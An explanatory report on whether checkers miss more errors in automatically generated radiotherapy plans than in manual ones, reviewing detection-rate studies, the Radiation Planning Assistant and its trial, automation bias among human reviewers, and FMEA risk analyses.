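# Do checkers catch fewer errors in automatically generated radiotherapy plans than in manually made ones?

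## How radiotherapy plans are made and checked

Radiotherapy treats cancer with high-energy radiation, which damages the DNA of tumour cells. In its most common form, a linear accelerator rotates around the patient and reshapes its beam as it moves, so that the dose builds up in the tumour and stays lower in nearby organs. The treatment plan specifies the beam angles and shapes, the amount of radiation from each direction and the point in the body at which the machine aims. The machine follows the same plan session after session, so a mistake in the plan recurs until somebody notices it.

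Hospitals therefore have several people, including a medical physicist, check each plan before the first session. Until recently, they were checking their colleagues' work. Software can now draw the outlines and compute the beams from a scan and a few typed entries, and the question is whether checkers miss more errors in these plans than in plans made by hand.

### One patient, from scan to treatment

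*Medical Physics Practice Guideline (MPPG) 11.a* (Xia, Sintay and colleagues, 2021), written on behalf of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM), sets out the usual planning steps and a minimum standard for checking them. For a man with prostate cancer, a radiation oncologist, the physician in charge, first orders a planning scan and specifies how he should lie and whether he needs a full bladder or an empty rectum. Radiation therapists take the CT scan and mark a reference point on his skin. Staff later use that mark to find the isocentre, the point in the patient around which the treatment machine rotates.

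The physician then writes the prescription (the site, technique, total dose and number of sessions) and draws outlines, called contours, on the scan. The main contour encloses the clinical target volume (CTV), the tissue meant to receive the prescribed dose, which here is the prostate and sometimes the seminal vesicles. Other contours mark the organs to spare, such as the bladder and rectum. Because the prostate moves and the patient's position varies slightly between sessions, the planner forms a planning target volume (PTV) by enlarging the CTV by a set distance, the PTV margin. Under the guideline, the physician alone is responsible for the prescription and the tumour contours. The physician may leave the PTV and the organ contours to the planner, with written instructions, but has to review all the contours before approving the plan.

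The next step is optimisation, which *Towards Human-Centric Intelligent Treatment Planning for Radiation Therapy* (Jafar and Jia, 2025) describes as a loop. The planner, usually a dosimetrist or a physicist, sets objectives in the planning software, such as enough dose across the PTV and no more than a certain dose to the rectum. The software searches for the machine settings that come closest to meeting them. The planner looks at the result, tightens one objective, relaxes another and runs the software again. This takes hours, and can take days if the physician keeps sending the plan back.

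Once the physician approves the plan, a physicist does the physics plan review, and the therapists do their own check before treatment. Xia and colleagues deliberately put critical items, such as the prescription and the isocentre, on both the physicist's and the therapists' checklists. They also recommend reviewing the plan again during the first weekly check of the patient's records, in case the first review missed a gross error.

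An automatic workflow changes the middle of this sequence. Most of the direct experiments on checking used the Radiation Planning Assistant (RPA), a web-based tool from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, built mainly for hospitals in poorer countries that lack planning staff. A user uploads the CT scan and fills in a form, the service request, with the prescription, targets and margins. The RPA then draws the contours with deep-learning models and computes the beams. For some cancers, people still draw part of the target. In head and neck cancer, the clinician outlines the visible tumour by hand and the RPA adds the surrounding areas at risk, according to *ARCHERY*, the protocol for a trial of the system (Aggarwal, Court and colleagues, 2023). The clinician does not need to do this for prostate cancer.

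| Step | Manual plan | Automatic plan |
|---|---|---|
| CT scan and skin marks | Therapists | Therapists |
| Prescription | Physician | Physician decides; a user types it into the service request |
| CTV and organ contours | Physician, often with the planner drawing organs | Software draws; physician reviews and edits |
| PTV margin | Planner applies it | User enters it; software applies it |
| Beam settings and optimisation | Planner, over repeated runs | Software |
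| Approval | Physician | Physician |
| Physics plan review | Physicist | Physicist |
| Check before treatment | Therapists | Therapists |

The right-hand column has no planner, which affects how plans are checked as well as how they are made. In their guideline, Xia and colleagues ask planners to look over the contours before they start and to go through a checklist when they finish. The planner's list includes the item "are the organ contours reasonable?", which has no direct counterpart on the physicist's list. A clinic that adopts automatic planning has to give that check to someone else.

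### Software that contours, software that plans, software that checks

People use "automation" for products that do different jobs. Baroudi, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, note that developers usually automate contouring and planning as separate tasks, which a clinic can then join into one workflow. Contouring software draws the contours, and clinicians correct them. In the studies they reviewed, the software cut total contouring time, including corrections, by 20% to 40%.

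Planning software replaces the planner's trial and error. "Knowledge-based" software uses earlier patients' plans to predict the dose distribution for a new patient's anatomy, then steers the optimisation towards that prediction. The RPA uses this method for its arc treatments, in which the machine delivers radiation while it rotates. Other programs follow explicit rules that imitate a human planner.

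Checking software examines the entries in a finished plan, for example whether the physician has signed the prescription and whether the dose in the plan matches the dose in the patient's record. Xia and colleagues consider such programs good at checking logistics and numerical consistency, but no substitute for a physicist who examines the dose distribution in three dimensions. A person may still need to check whether the isocentre in the plan matches the mark on the patient's skin.

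A clinic can own any of these programs without the others, which complicates comparisons. If a hospital buys planning software and checking software in the same year and its physicists then catch more errors, the improvement may be due entirely to the checking software, which would have helped just as much with manual plans.

### What a physics plan review covers

For a long time, physicists had little specific guidance on what to check. AAPM set up Task Group 275 (TG-275) to provide it, and the group reported in Ford, Conroy and colleagues (2020), *Strategies for Effective Physics Plan and Chart Review in Radiation Therapy*. The group used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which experts list the distinct ways a process can fail, called failure modes, and score each for risk. It identified 112 high-risk failure modes for the initial review of photon and electron treatments, and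 55 for the weekly and end-of-treatment reviews.

For the man with prostate cancer, much of the review consists of comparisons. Following the physicist's list in Xia and colleagues' guideline, the physicist confirms that the planner used the right scan, that the dose and schedule match the physician's prescription, and that the isocentre agrees with the scan records and the skin marks. Xia and colleagues cite a report from RO-ILS, a US system through which clinics share incidents, in which 15% of events involved a wrong isocentre. The physicist also checks that the machine will not collide with the couch or the patient, and that an independent dose calculation comes within 5% of the first.

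According to the guideline, the accuracy of the prescription is beyond a physicist's training and responsibility, but physicists should know the common regimens well enough to question an obvious mistake. TG-275 assigns more checks to the physicist than the guideline does, because the guideline gives some of them to planners and therapists.

Physicists vary a good deal in what they check. In early 2016 the task group surveyed AAPM members. *AAPM task group report 275.S* (Schofield, Conroy and colleagues, 2023) analyses 1,370 responses from the United States and Canada about 151 items that a physicist might check in an initial review. Checking that a plan conforms to clinical trial guidelines was routine for 66.9% of respondents in academic clinics and 51.0% elsewhere. The report also traces the ten failure modes with the highest risk scores to 28 separate checks. For 22 of these, the share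 of physicists who performed the check differed by at least five percentage points between types of clinic, for instance between large and small ones. A physicist can therefore miss an error either by checking the item and seeing nothing wrong or by never checking it.

An error is a departure from what the physician intended, or from the facts about the patient or the machine: the wrong scan, a margin of 5 mm where the physician asked for 7, an isocentre that has shifted. A reviewer might also object to a plan that has no errors but gives the rectum more dose than it needed to. Xia and colleagues call freedom from errors plan "integrity" and distinguish it from plan quality, for which the physician is ultimately responsible. Poor quality harms patients. Jafar and Jia cite an analysis of RTOG 0126, a prostate cancer trial, in which 9.1% of patients received plans with a risk of complications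 10% higher than necessary, although nobody had entered a wrong number. The best achievable plan for a given patient is unknown, so a mediocre plan can pass every check.

Differences between contours can be errors or normal variation. Physicians differ when they outline the same organ, and Baroudi and colleagues describe this variation as the main uncertainty in planning for most tumour sites. A contour that runs two millimetres outside a colleague's would hardly count as an error, but one that omits the seminal vesicles when the physician meant to treat them clearly would. Counting contouring errors therefore requires a threshold somewhere between those cases. A stricter threshold will increase the number of errors and probably the number that checkers miss, because the additional errors are subtle.

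### Counting what checkers find

A seeded error is one put into a plan on purpose, so that the number of errors present is known. In an invented example, a researcher gives a physicist 20 plans, 4 of which contain one seeded error each. The physicist flags 5 plans. She has found the seeded error in 3 of them, and the other 2 were correct.

Her detection rate, also called sensitivity, is the number of errors she found divided by the number present: 3 / 4 = 75%. The 2 correct plans she flagged are false alarms. Her specificity is the share of correct plans she did not flag: 14 / 16 = 87.5%.

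Neither her detection rate nor her specificity means much without the other. If she had flagged all 20 plans, her detection rate would have been 100% but her specificity zero, and the planners would soon have stopped reading her comments. Her detection rate also depends on whether researchers count flagged plans or identified errors. If she flags a plan with a wrong isocentre because she dislikes the rectal dose, that counts as a catch only under the first rule. And with only 4 errors present, one more catch would have raised her detection rate from 75% to 100%, so a large difference in a small experiment may come from a single catch.

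In everyday work, nobody knows how many errors the plans contain, so nobody can calculate what share the checkers catch. A clinic's log might show that physicists caught three errors last month, but not whether there were four or ten to find. Researchers get round this by deliberately putting errors into plans, but the measured detection rates for manual plans are hard to interpret without knowing how each study established the number of errors present. If checkers have automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, they should find a smaller share of the same errors in automatic plans than in manual ones.

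### How far automatic planning has reached clinics

By late 2026, automatic contouring was well established in some hospitals, but automatic planning was less widely used. *Global spotlight editorial* (Kovalchuk, Court and colleagues, 2026) contains accounts from physicists in Texas, Beijing and Florence. At the National Cancer Center in Beijing, an AI model produced contours for all 11,519 patients treated in 2025, and physicians reviewed them and corrected them where necessary. AI-based planning was used for 1,584 of those patients (13.8%), and the models only predicted starting objectives for the optimisation. In Italy, a 2021 study found that nearly half of centres had automated planning available, but only about a third used it on patients. These reports cover particular places and are not based on a worldwide count.

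The RPA does both jobs, has clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration, and is in early use in South Africa. *Leveraging large language models for heuristic usability assessment of medical software* (February 2026) reports that it had been in clinical use for over a year. For *Artificial Intelligence–Based Radiotherapy Contouring and Planning* (Court, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), 31 radiation oncologists in six countries scored the RPA's output for 75 cases. They scored 81% of the cervical cancer plans based on bony landmarks as usable without changes and 93% as usable with at most minor edits.

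ARCHERY, the larger test, was designed by Aggarwal and colleagues for six public hospitals in India, Jordan, Malaysia and South Africa, with 330 patients for each of three cancers: cervical, prostate, and head and neck. For each patient, local staff made a manual plan and the RPA made an automatic one from the same scan. The hospitals used only the manual plans for treatment. Two experienced oncologists independently scored the automatic contours on a four-point scale, with a third to settle disagreements, and software compared the doses with preset limits. If a dose missed its limit, two reviewers judged whether something about the case, such as an extensive tumour, excused it. A plan was acceptable only if both its contours and its doses passed. It failed if it needed major edits, meaning edits without which the patient's chance of cure might suffer.

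Ajay Aggarwal presented the cervical and prostate results on 18 May at the congress of the European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology (ESTRO) in Stockholm (ESTRO, *Highlights*, 2026). The trial team has not yet published these results in full. King's College London's *AI tool for radiotherapy shows promise in global effort* (2026) reports that the RPA planned to a high standard in more than 95% of cervical cancer cases and 85% of prostate cases, and that the head and neck results are due later in the year. The university describes the prostate figure as still suitable for routine use, but the trial's protocol was more demanding. It assumed that 95% of plans would be acceptable, set the number of patients to keep the lower confidence limit above 90%, and suggested that clinicians would be unlikely to accept a rate such as 80%. With about 330 patients, a result of 85% has a confidence interval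 of very roughly 81% to 89%, which is entirely below 90%.

ARCHERY measured the quality of plans and cannot provide an error detection rate. Nobody seeded errors into the plans, the expert reviewers graded the software, and the protocol kept the participating hospitals blind to the results of the automatic plans. The prostate result does bear on how much work checkers would have. If the 85% refers to the protocol's measure of acceptability, as seems likely, roughly one automatic prostate plan in seven needed a major correction. In routine use, a physician or a physicist would have to identify those plans.

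## How many errors checkers catch in manually made plans

To tell whether checkers miss more errors in automatic plans, we need to know how many they miss in manual ones. Researchers have estimated this by reviewing records of real incidents and by deliberately adding errors to plans. One often-quoted figure, 63% for physics plan review, comes from incident records and is not a detection rate.

### What physicists could have caught and what they did catch

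The 63% comes from *Quality control quantification (QCQ)* (2012), in which Ford, Terezakis and colleagues analysed incidents that staff at two academic clinics had voluntarily reported between 2007 and 2010. There were 4,407 reports, and none of the incidents harmed a patient. The researchers graded each incident's potential severity on a scale from the French Nuclear Safety Authority, then selected the 292 that scored above 3 and a random 30 of the less serious ones. For each of these, they asked which of 15 common checks could have detected the incident. Physics plan review could have detected 63%, and no other single check reached 50%.

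The 63% is the share of reported incidents that fell within the scope of physics plan review, so a physicist would reach it only by doing every relevant check correctly. If a physicist approves a plan with a misplaced isocentre and a therapist notices it at the machine the next day, this method still counts the incident in favour of plan review, because checking the isocentre is part of that review, even though the physicist missed the error. Ford told Medical Xpress (2011) that a checklist of such reviews was a key to safety "assuming it's used consistently correctly, which it often isn't". Cancer Care Ontario's guidance on plan checks (2020) omits this caveat and describes the result as "a detection rate of >60%".

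The paper's other well-known figure, 97% for seven checks combined, has the same basis. An incident counted as detectable if at least one check in the set could have caught it. The set included the physicist's and the physician's plan reviews, the weekly chart check, a pause by the therapists before they turn on the beam, and measurements of the beam during treatment. Adding more checks did not raise the figure, so no routine check could have caught the few remaining incidents. A test run of the plan on the machine, which clinics commonly do before treatment, added little.

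On average, four checks could have caught each serious incident. How much protection they give depends on how often each one works in practice. If each caught an error 40% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would catch it 87% of the time. The true figure would probably be lower, because several people work from the same documents and may overlook the same thing.

Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors*, compared the errors physicists caught with those they could have caught. They started with 522 near misses that one institution had logged over three years, all with potentially severe or critical consequences, and excluded 166 that arose after the physics review. They judged that physicists had detected or could have detected 180 (51%) of the remaining 356. Only 125 of those 180 went through a physics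 review, presumably because somebody had caught many of the others earlier. Physicists caught 47 of the 125 (38%, 95% confidence interval roughly 30% to 46%).

*Quantifying the Effectiveness of the Physics Pre-Treatment Plan Review*, a 2015 conference abstract from the University of Washington, reported a similar result. In two years of near misses, physicists caught 31 of the 73 events they could have detected (42%). The data probably overlap with those in the later paper, so the agreement adds little evidence.

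The 38% is the closest thing to a detection rate from everyday work, but it could be too high or too low because it comes from an incident log. The log leaves out errors that nobody noticed, which would lower the rate. It also leaves out cases where a physicist spotted a mistake and asked the planner to fix it but never filed a report, and counting those would raise the rate. Gopan and colleagues looked only at potentially serious events, which people may be more likely to report, but nobody knows which omission is larger.

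Judgements of how many events a physicist "could have" caught also vary. The figure was 63% in the 2012 study, 51% in Gopan and colleagues' near-miss study, and 81% when they assessed 81 events from SAFRON, an international database of radiotherapy incidents. The kinds of incident differed too. In the near-miss study, checking the isocentre was the most useful single step and could have caught 39 of the 180 detectable events. In SAFRON, 23 of the 66 detectable events could have been caught by comparing the beam settings in the plan with those in the record-and-verify system, the software that passes settings to the treatment machine and logs each session. Gopan and colleagues estimated that checking software could have detected 64% of the SAFRON events but only 29% of those in the near-miss study.

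### Seeded errors in mock charts

Researchers who plant errors in plans know how many there are to find. In *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans to quantify the effectiveness* (Gopan, Smith and colleagues, 2018), eight physicists reviewed six mock patient charts as they would before a real treatment. The charts contained 17 errors, which the researchers had chosen from real incident reports for their frequency and severity. At least six physicists reviewed each chart, which produced 113 opportunities to catch an error. The physicists caught the error in 67% of these, with a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 75%. That interval is probably too narrow, because one careless or unusually sharp reviewer affects many of the 113 results.

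Checkers caught some errors much more often than others. The counts in the last column below are those that match the published percentages and intervals. A DRR (digitally reconstructed radiograph) is an X-ray-like image that the planning software computes from the CT scan. Therapists compare it with real X-rays of the patient on the treatment couch.

| Seeded error | Detection rate | 95% interval | Implied count |
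|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong isocentre in the DRR | 93% | 70–99% | 14 of 15 |
| Planned dose differs from prescribed dose | 92% | 67–99% | 12 of 13 |
| Invalid quality assurance (QA) | 85% | 58–96% | 11 of 13 |
| Isocentre wrongly located in the planning system | 38% | 18–64% | 5 of 13 |
| Wrong CT scan | 0% | 0–39% | 0 of 6 |

Any overall detection rate depends on which errors researchers plant. If the researchers had planted more wrong scans and fewer dose mismatches, the same physicists working just as carefully would have scored well below 67%.

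The wrong scan may be so hard to notice because the rest of the plan is consistent with it. The contours fit the anatomy on the scan, the beams fit the contours and the dose looks sensible, so a physicist has to go back and ask whether this was the scan the physician meant. A dose mismatch, by contrast, leaves two different numbers in the chart. But errors that can be found by comparing numbers are also missed. *Simulated Errors in Mock Radiotherapy Plans to Quantify the Effectiveness* (Gopan, Kalet and colleagues, 2016) reports an early version of the experiment, with 13 errors, in which physicists detected wrong beam settings in the record-and-verify system in only 38% of reviews (interval 18% to 61%). Checking those settings means comparing a lot of numbers.

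The overall detection rate in the early version was 65%, with an interval of 51% to 75%. That version also included a plan that had failed its QA before treatment. Every physicist who reviewed the plan noticed the failure, but fewer than 20% reported the error that had caused it, so the detection rate for this plan depends on which of the two counts as detection. Noticing the failure may be enough to protect the patient if treatment stops while somebody investigates. It is less useful if the clinic repeats the measurement, gets a pass and carries on.

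### Physicians reviewing one another's plans

Physicians also review one another's plans at meetings called chart rounds, which are usually held weekly. Treatment has often begun by then. In *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds* (Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly, 2020), researchers at Yale inserted 20 plans with simulated errors among the real ones. The physicians detected 11 of the 20 (55%). Because the sample was small, the confidence interval for the detection rate is wide, from about 34% to 74%.

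This was peer review by physicians, so its result should not be used as the detection rate for physics plan review. A group of physicians looking at a case for about a minute mainly judges whether the treatment makes sense, and has little chance to compare beam settings or trace an isocentre back to the scan.

The study's meetings moved quickly, even for chart rounds. They covered about 48 cases in an hour, at an average of 75 seconds each, according to an accompanying editorial by Chera, Potters and Marks (2020), *Restructuring Our Approach to Peer Review*. *Validation of a Novel Data-Driven Algorithm to Detect Atypical Prescriptions* puts the usual average at about 2.7 minutes per patient, rising to 7 minutes when a case needs discussion. The Yale physicians detected 75% of the erroneous plans shown in the first half hour (9 of 12) and 25% of those shown in the last (2 of 8). Tiredness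 could explain the drop, and so could some people leaving before the end, which left fewer to spot errors. The numbers are also too small to rule out chance.

The study also did not stay fully blinded. As more of the senior physicians learned of it, detection rose from 33% (3 of 9 plans) in the first five weeks to 73% (8 of 11) in the last four, though chance could again account for some of the rise. If the rise was real, the early weeks better reflect routine practice, and 55% is too high. Other features of the study may make 55% too low. Most of the errors were in palliative cases, which physicians may think need less scrutiny. Chera and colleagues also suspect that junior doctors hesitated to speak up in front of their seniors, so they may have noticed some of the errors counted as missed.

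People who expect errors probably look harder for them, so the 67% figure from the mock charts is more likely to overstate everyday performance than to understate it. The physicists in Gopan and colleagues' 2018 study reviewed charts with an average of nearly three serious errors each. In ordinary work, a physicist may check several plans before encountering one significant problem, according to an AAPM report on simulated error training (2024). Talcott and colleagues proposed taking advantage of reviewers' expectations by shortening chart rounds and routinely inserting plans with errors, so that reviewers always have something to find.

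### Why a count of errors found is not a detection rate

Clinics more often publish what their checkers found. At a university clinic in Kiel, Germany, one senior physicist recorded every error he noticed over 14 months of plan reviews. Siebert, Hirt and colleagues (2023), in *Errors detected during physics plan review for external beam radiotherapy treatment plans*, report 110 errors in 1,056 plans. They classed 41 as grave, meaning they could have harmed the patient, and 69 as slight. The most common grave error, found 19 times, was a wrong gantry angle (the angle of the machine's rotating arm) on a field used to position the patient. The most common slight error, found 24 times, was a wrong field label.

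The physicist found about 10 errors per 100 plans, but no one in Kiel could have known how many errors the plans contained. He caught 92% of them if there were 120, but 37% if there were 300.

The same gap makes comparisons within the clinic hard to interpret. Siebert and colleagues found no association between staff shortages and the frequency of errors (p = 0.298). Shortages may have done no harm, or rushed planners may have made more mistakes while the physicist, also rushed, noticed a smaller share of them, leaving the count unchanged. Similarly, if a clinic switched to automatic planning and its physicists reported half as many errors, the plans might contain fewer errors or the physicists might be catching a smaller share of them.

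The number of problems found also depends heavily on what checkers record. The 2025 paper on atypical prescriptions cites a study that found 37 errors in 5,635 treatments, less than 1%. At Northwell Health in New York, where physicians and other staff review cases before planning starts, Chera and colleagues report that 28% of nearly 12,000 cases needed a modification. These rates are not directly comparable, because Northwell's reviewers were looking for improvements to prescriptions and contours as well as mistakes.

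The newest evidence on manual checking comes from Semeniuk and Wroe (2026), *Development and evaluation of an automated report‐based chart checking tool*. They ran a program, which checks more than fifty items, on 159 plans that physicists had already approved. It found at least one error in about 37% of them. In a separate batch of 463 plans that no physicist had yet checked, it found errors in about 49%.

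The two figures are not directly comparable, because the batches contained different plans and a different mix of treatments, and the program did not check the physicians' written directives in the approved batch. So the difference between them, about a quarter of the faulty plans, is not a reliable measure of how many the physicists fixed. Most of the errors were minor. The largest group concerned imaging for patient positioning, for example when staff had scheduled two types of image and the physician had prescribed one. When Semeniuk and Wroe added that item to the program in October 2024, the share of unchecked plans with an error rose from about 25% to about 55%, almost entirely because the definition of an error had changed.

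Staff had to redo five plans because of serious errors in the isocentre, the number of sessions, the beam geometry or the contours. The 37% includes only problems that one program could recognise. The physicist, not the program, has to confirm that the planner used the right scan, and none of the physicists noticed the wrong scan in the mock charts. The approved plans may contain other errors, including some more serious than an unnecessary X-ray.

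### The baseline for automatic plans

A reasonable estimate is that physicists reviewing manual plans catch about 40% to 70% of the serious errors they could in principle detect. The lower figure comes from real near misses and the upper one from mock charts. Sampling error alone would widen the range to roughly 30% to 75%. The 63% from 2012 measures something else, so it falls within this range only by coincidence. All these rates are at least eight years old, and there appears to be no seeded-error study of manual plans from 2025 or 2026 to replace them.

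Rates for particular errors allow a fairer comparison, though small samples limit any comparison between separate studies. *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) tested physicists on automatic prostate plans and reports that they caught 80% of wrong prescriptions, which the researchers describe as higher than generally reported for physics review. That is higher than the 67% average from the mock charts, but lower than the 92% detection rate for the most similar error in those charts, a planned dose that differed from the prescribed one. Whether automatic plans look easier or harder to check therefore depends on the baseline, and the numbers are too small to establish either.

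Physicists were poor at noticing a wrong scan or a misplaced isocentre, and at tracing a failed QA result to its cause, in charts that did not involve automatic planning. Court and colleagues note that AAPM's Task Group 275 also considered PTV margins often very challenging for physicists to review effectively. A physicist who misses a wrong margin in an automatic plan might well have missed it in a manual one.

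## Why automation might lower the detection rate

Physicists miss a good share of the serious errors in manual plans. Some researchers, including several who develop planning software, expect them to miss a larger share once software does the planning. In *The Development and Validation of a Physics Safety Checklist*, a conference abstract from the MD Anderson group behind the RPA, Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022) accept that automation may make errors rarer, but add that it may also make them harder to detect before approval, "due to reduced human interaction". Members of the group had already warned in *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* (Kisling, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) that automation could add risks of its own, because there would be no person working on the plan to notice what the software had missed.

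### Lost chances to notice an error

A planner working on the man with prostate cancer has his scan open for hours. She may notice that his bladder is nearly empty although the physician asked for a full one, or that he has a metal hip nobody mentioned. If the prostate contour mistakenly extends into the rectum, she may be unable to lower the rectal dose however she adjusts the objectives, and will probably look for the reason. She finds these errors because they interfere with her work, even though she isn't checking for them. With the RPA, after a user approves the scan and fills in the service request, nobody needs to work with the scan until the physician reviews the finished plan.

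Removing the planner lowers the share of errors the whole clinic catches, but not necessarily the share the physicist catches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clinic's manual plans contain 100 errors. Planners notice 40 during planning, and physicists catch half of the remaining 60 and miss 30. If automation removed the planners and changed nothing else, physicists would catch 50 errors and miss 50. Their detection rate would still be 50%, but 20 more errors would go undetected. The software would have to cut errors from 100 to 60 to keep the number missed at 30.

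Automation might even raise the physicist's own detection rate. Planners probably catch the more obvious errors. Without planners, those errors would reach the physicist, who would spot them more easily than the ones she usually sees. A clinic could then record a higher detection rate at physics review while more errors reached its patients.

It is unclear how many errors planners catch. In Gopan and colleagues' study, 55 detectable near misses never reached physics review. Planners may have caught some of them, but therapists or physicians could have caught them instead.

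Carlos Cardenas disputes that much is lost when planning is automated. In the published debate *Parallel/Opposed* (2026), he argues that designers of planning software should minimise human intervention, and points out that people still define the prescription and approve the plan. The software removes the repeated trial and error on each case. How much is lost therefore depends partly on what planners notice during that trial and error. If they spot most mistakes when they first open the scan, a clinic could keep that step and automate the rest, but a quick look at the scan would be a poor substitute if they spot mistakes only when the optimisation goes wrong.

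### How the checkers themselves might change

The rest of the argument, about the physicist and the physician who review the finished plan, does predict a lower detection rate. One worry is that they will pay less attention. *Is full-automation in radiotherapy treatment planning ready for take off?* (Callens, Malone and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from aviation and lists complacency and overreliance among the risks. *Automation in the radiotherapy workflow* (McEntee, 2023) reports that at a 2023 meeting of radiation oncologists in San Diego, Elizabeth Covington of the University of Michigan distinguished automation bias from complacency, the failure to supervise software closely enough.

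Covington was discussing software that checks plans, but complacency and automation bias could also affect a physicist reviewing an automatic plan. If she doesn't measure the PTV margin because the software applied it, she is being complacent. If she measures 3 mm where she expected 6 mm and assumes the software had a reason, she is showing automation bias. Training her to measure margins would help with complacency but not with automation bias.

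Good planning software could make checkers more complacent. A physicist who has approved 50 sound plans in a row has reason to expect the next one to be sound too, and may look less hard for errors. The detection rate could then fall because the plans had improved. Patients might still be safer, since fewer errors can go undetected if the plans contain far fewer to begin with, even when checkers catch a smaller share of them.

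Reviewers may also lose the skill to recognise a bad plan. *Medical physicist should be a planner in the treatment planning process* (2025) argues that, for plans made by people, a physicist who doesn't understand planning has to rely on the dosimetrist's judgement and assume that the dosimetrist has done everything correctly. Such a physicist would depend on planning software in much the same way, and couldn't ask it to explain an odd beam angle. Kovalchuk and colleagues accept that some practical abilities may decline where staff use the software passively, but they expect expertise to shift towards supervising and validating these systems, which also takes a high level of knowledge.

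The closest measurement of lost skill comes from brachytherapy, in which clinicians place a radioactive source in or near the tumour. *An assessment of skill erosion on high‐dose rate brachytherapy treatment planning* (2025) compared physicists currently on the brachytherapy service with colleagues who were off it. The plans of the physicists on service varied significantly less on 10 of 19 measures. Physicians judged 17 of their 20 plans acceptable (85%), compared with 21 of 28 (75%) from the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

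This is decent evidence that planning skill fades without practice. It is weaker evidence about checking, because the researchers measured how consistently physicists made plans, and a physicist may still recognise a misplaced isocentre long after she has become slow at optimising. The physicists were also out of practice because of the rota rather than automation. If automation does erode skill, the effect may take years to appear, because physicists who trained on manual plans could do well in an experiment today while their successors could do worse.

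Checkers may also be unfamiliar with the errors that automation makes. David Wiant, a physicist at Cone Health in North Carolina, told the San Diego meeting that automated planning can produce unexpected results, almost always because the patient has an unusual feature, such as an implanted device or earlier radiotherapy. The RPA version that Kisling and colleagues assessed located the isocentre by searching the scan for three small markers on the patient's skin, and a wire on the skin could cause it to put the isocentre in the wrong place. A person would probably recognise the wire. But an unfamiliar cause like this can produce a familiar error, which the physicist can find by comparing the plan with the skin marks, as she would if a planner had misplaced the isocentre.

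### Scoring the risks

Much of the published support for these worries comes from FMEA, the method TG-275 used to pick out high-risk failures. A team first divides the process into steps. For each step, it lists the failure modes and their possible causes. The team then gives each cause three scores from 1 to 10:

- Occurrence: how likely the failure is.
- Severity: how much harm it would do.
- Detectability: how likely it is to go unnoticed. A high score means that the failure is hard to detect.

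Multiplying the three gives the risk priority number (RPN), which runs from 1 to 1,000. Teams use it to decide which problems to tackle first.

Kisling and colleagues applied this method to the RPA's planning for cervical cancer with four fixed beams. Three physicists and a radiation oncologist divided the process into 30 steps, and the physicists identified 68 failure modes with 113 causes. Six physicists from South Africa and Botswana, whose clinics might use the system, checked that the list fitted their practice. The original three physicists then agreed on the scores. They based the occurrence scores for software failures on tests with about 500 scans. A failure that happened twice, for example, scored 6. They estimated the rest from experience.

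In one failure mode, the physician approves the plan without a comprehensive review. The team gave this 3 for occurrence because they thought it unlikely, 10 for severity because a poor plan could do great harm, and 10 for detectability because an incomplete review would be very hard to notice. The RPN was therefore 3 × 10 × 10 = 300.

The team then estimated how far a quality assurance (QA) programme would reduce the risks. The programme's software uses a second method to repeat steps such as finding the isocentre, and compares the plan's settings with expected values. The programme also prompts staff to make particular checks by hand. For each cause, the team judged whether these measures would be very, moderately or somewhat effective, and assumed that 20%, 50% or 80%, respectively, of the previously undetected failures would still be missed. It converted the results back into detectability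 scores.

| Failure and cause | RPN without the QA programme (occurrence × severity × detectability) | RPN with the QA programme |
|---|---|---|
| Software misplaces the isocentre because of other markers on the skin | 7 × 9 × 8 = 504 | 7 × 9 × 5 = 315 |
| Algorithm shapes the beam inappropriately | 10 × 7 × 6 = 420 | 10 × 7 × 4 = 280 |
| Physician does no comprehensive review | 3 × 10 × 10 = 300 | 3 × 10 × 10 = 300 |
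| User leaves the default prescription when the physician wanted another | 4 × 9 × 7 = 252 | 4 × 9 × 7 = 252 |

The average risk priority number (RPN) over all causes fell from 91 to 68, but the RPN for the physician's review stayed at 300 and moved from fourth highest to second highest. Software can confirm that two methods give the same isocentre much more easily than it can establish whether a physician studied a plan before approving it.

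The detectability score also stayed the same for the prescription error, in which the default is wrongly left unchanged. This error is hard to spot because the default is the usual prescription for that kind of patient, so the plan looks normal unless somebody compares it with what the physician wanted. With the QA programme in place, the team gave the opposite error, wrongly changing the default, a slightly better score of 6.

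In a larger analysis of the RPA, automation bias was among the main causes of risk. *Curbing the Errors From Automated Tools Based On An FMEA* (Nealon, Balter and colleagues, 2021), a conference abstract, describes the team's twenty 90-minute meetings, which included physicists, therapists, dosimetrists, a physician's representative and RPA developers. The journal version, *Using Failure Mode and Effects Analysis to Evaluate Risk*, appeared in 2022. The team listed 290 failure modes, 164 (57%) of which also occur in manual work. They attributed the ten with the highest scores to automation bias, user mistakes and software errors.

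The 126 additional failure modes support the claim that reviewers will meet unfamiliar errors, but their number doesn't show how often those errors happen or whether reviewers would miss them. The team changed the RPA to reduce the 21 risks with an RPN above 125, for instance by removing unnecessary entries from its forms. It also improved the training to stress that users must review the output. When it rescored the risks, the mean RPN had fallen from 56.3 to 33.7 and the highest from 486 to 288.

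### The European analysis

*Multicentre prospective risk analysis of a fully automated radiotherapy workflow* (De Kerf, Barragán-Montero and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct expert support for the view that automation might lower the detection rate. Teams at eight European centres scored the risks of a hypothetical workflow in which software did everything between the CT scan and the finished plan. A radiation oncologist and a physicist then reviewed the plan, with no other human or automated checks.

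Some centres score more harshly than others, so De Kerf and colleagues divided each score by the highest that the same centre had given on that scale, then multiplied the three results to get a normalised risk. For example, if a centre's highest scores were 8 for occurrence and 10 on the other two scales, a failure it scored 4 for occurrence and 9 on each of the others would have a normalised risk of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.41. For each workflow step, they averaged the eight centres' highest normalised risks.

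Manual review had the highest average score, 0.46, compared with 0.44 for automatic contouring, 0.25 for automatic planning and 0.07 for the software that coordinated the steps. Inadequate review scored highly because the teams thought it would be harmful and hard to detect. In their comments, they also worried that staff would lose the skill to recognise poor contours and plans. De Kerf and colleagues argue that reviewers will easily see large errors and that small ones do little harm, so the review matters most for "mid-level" errors.

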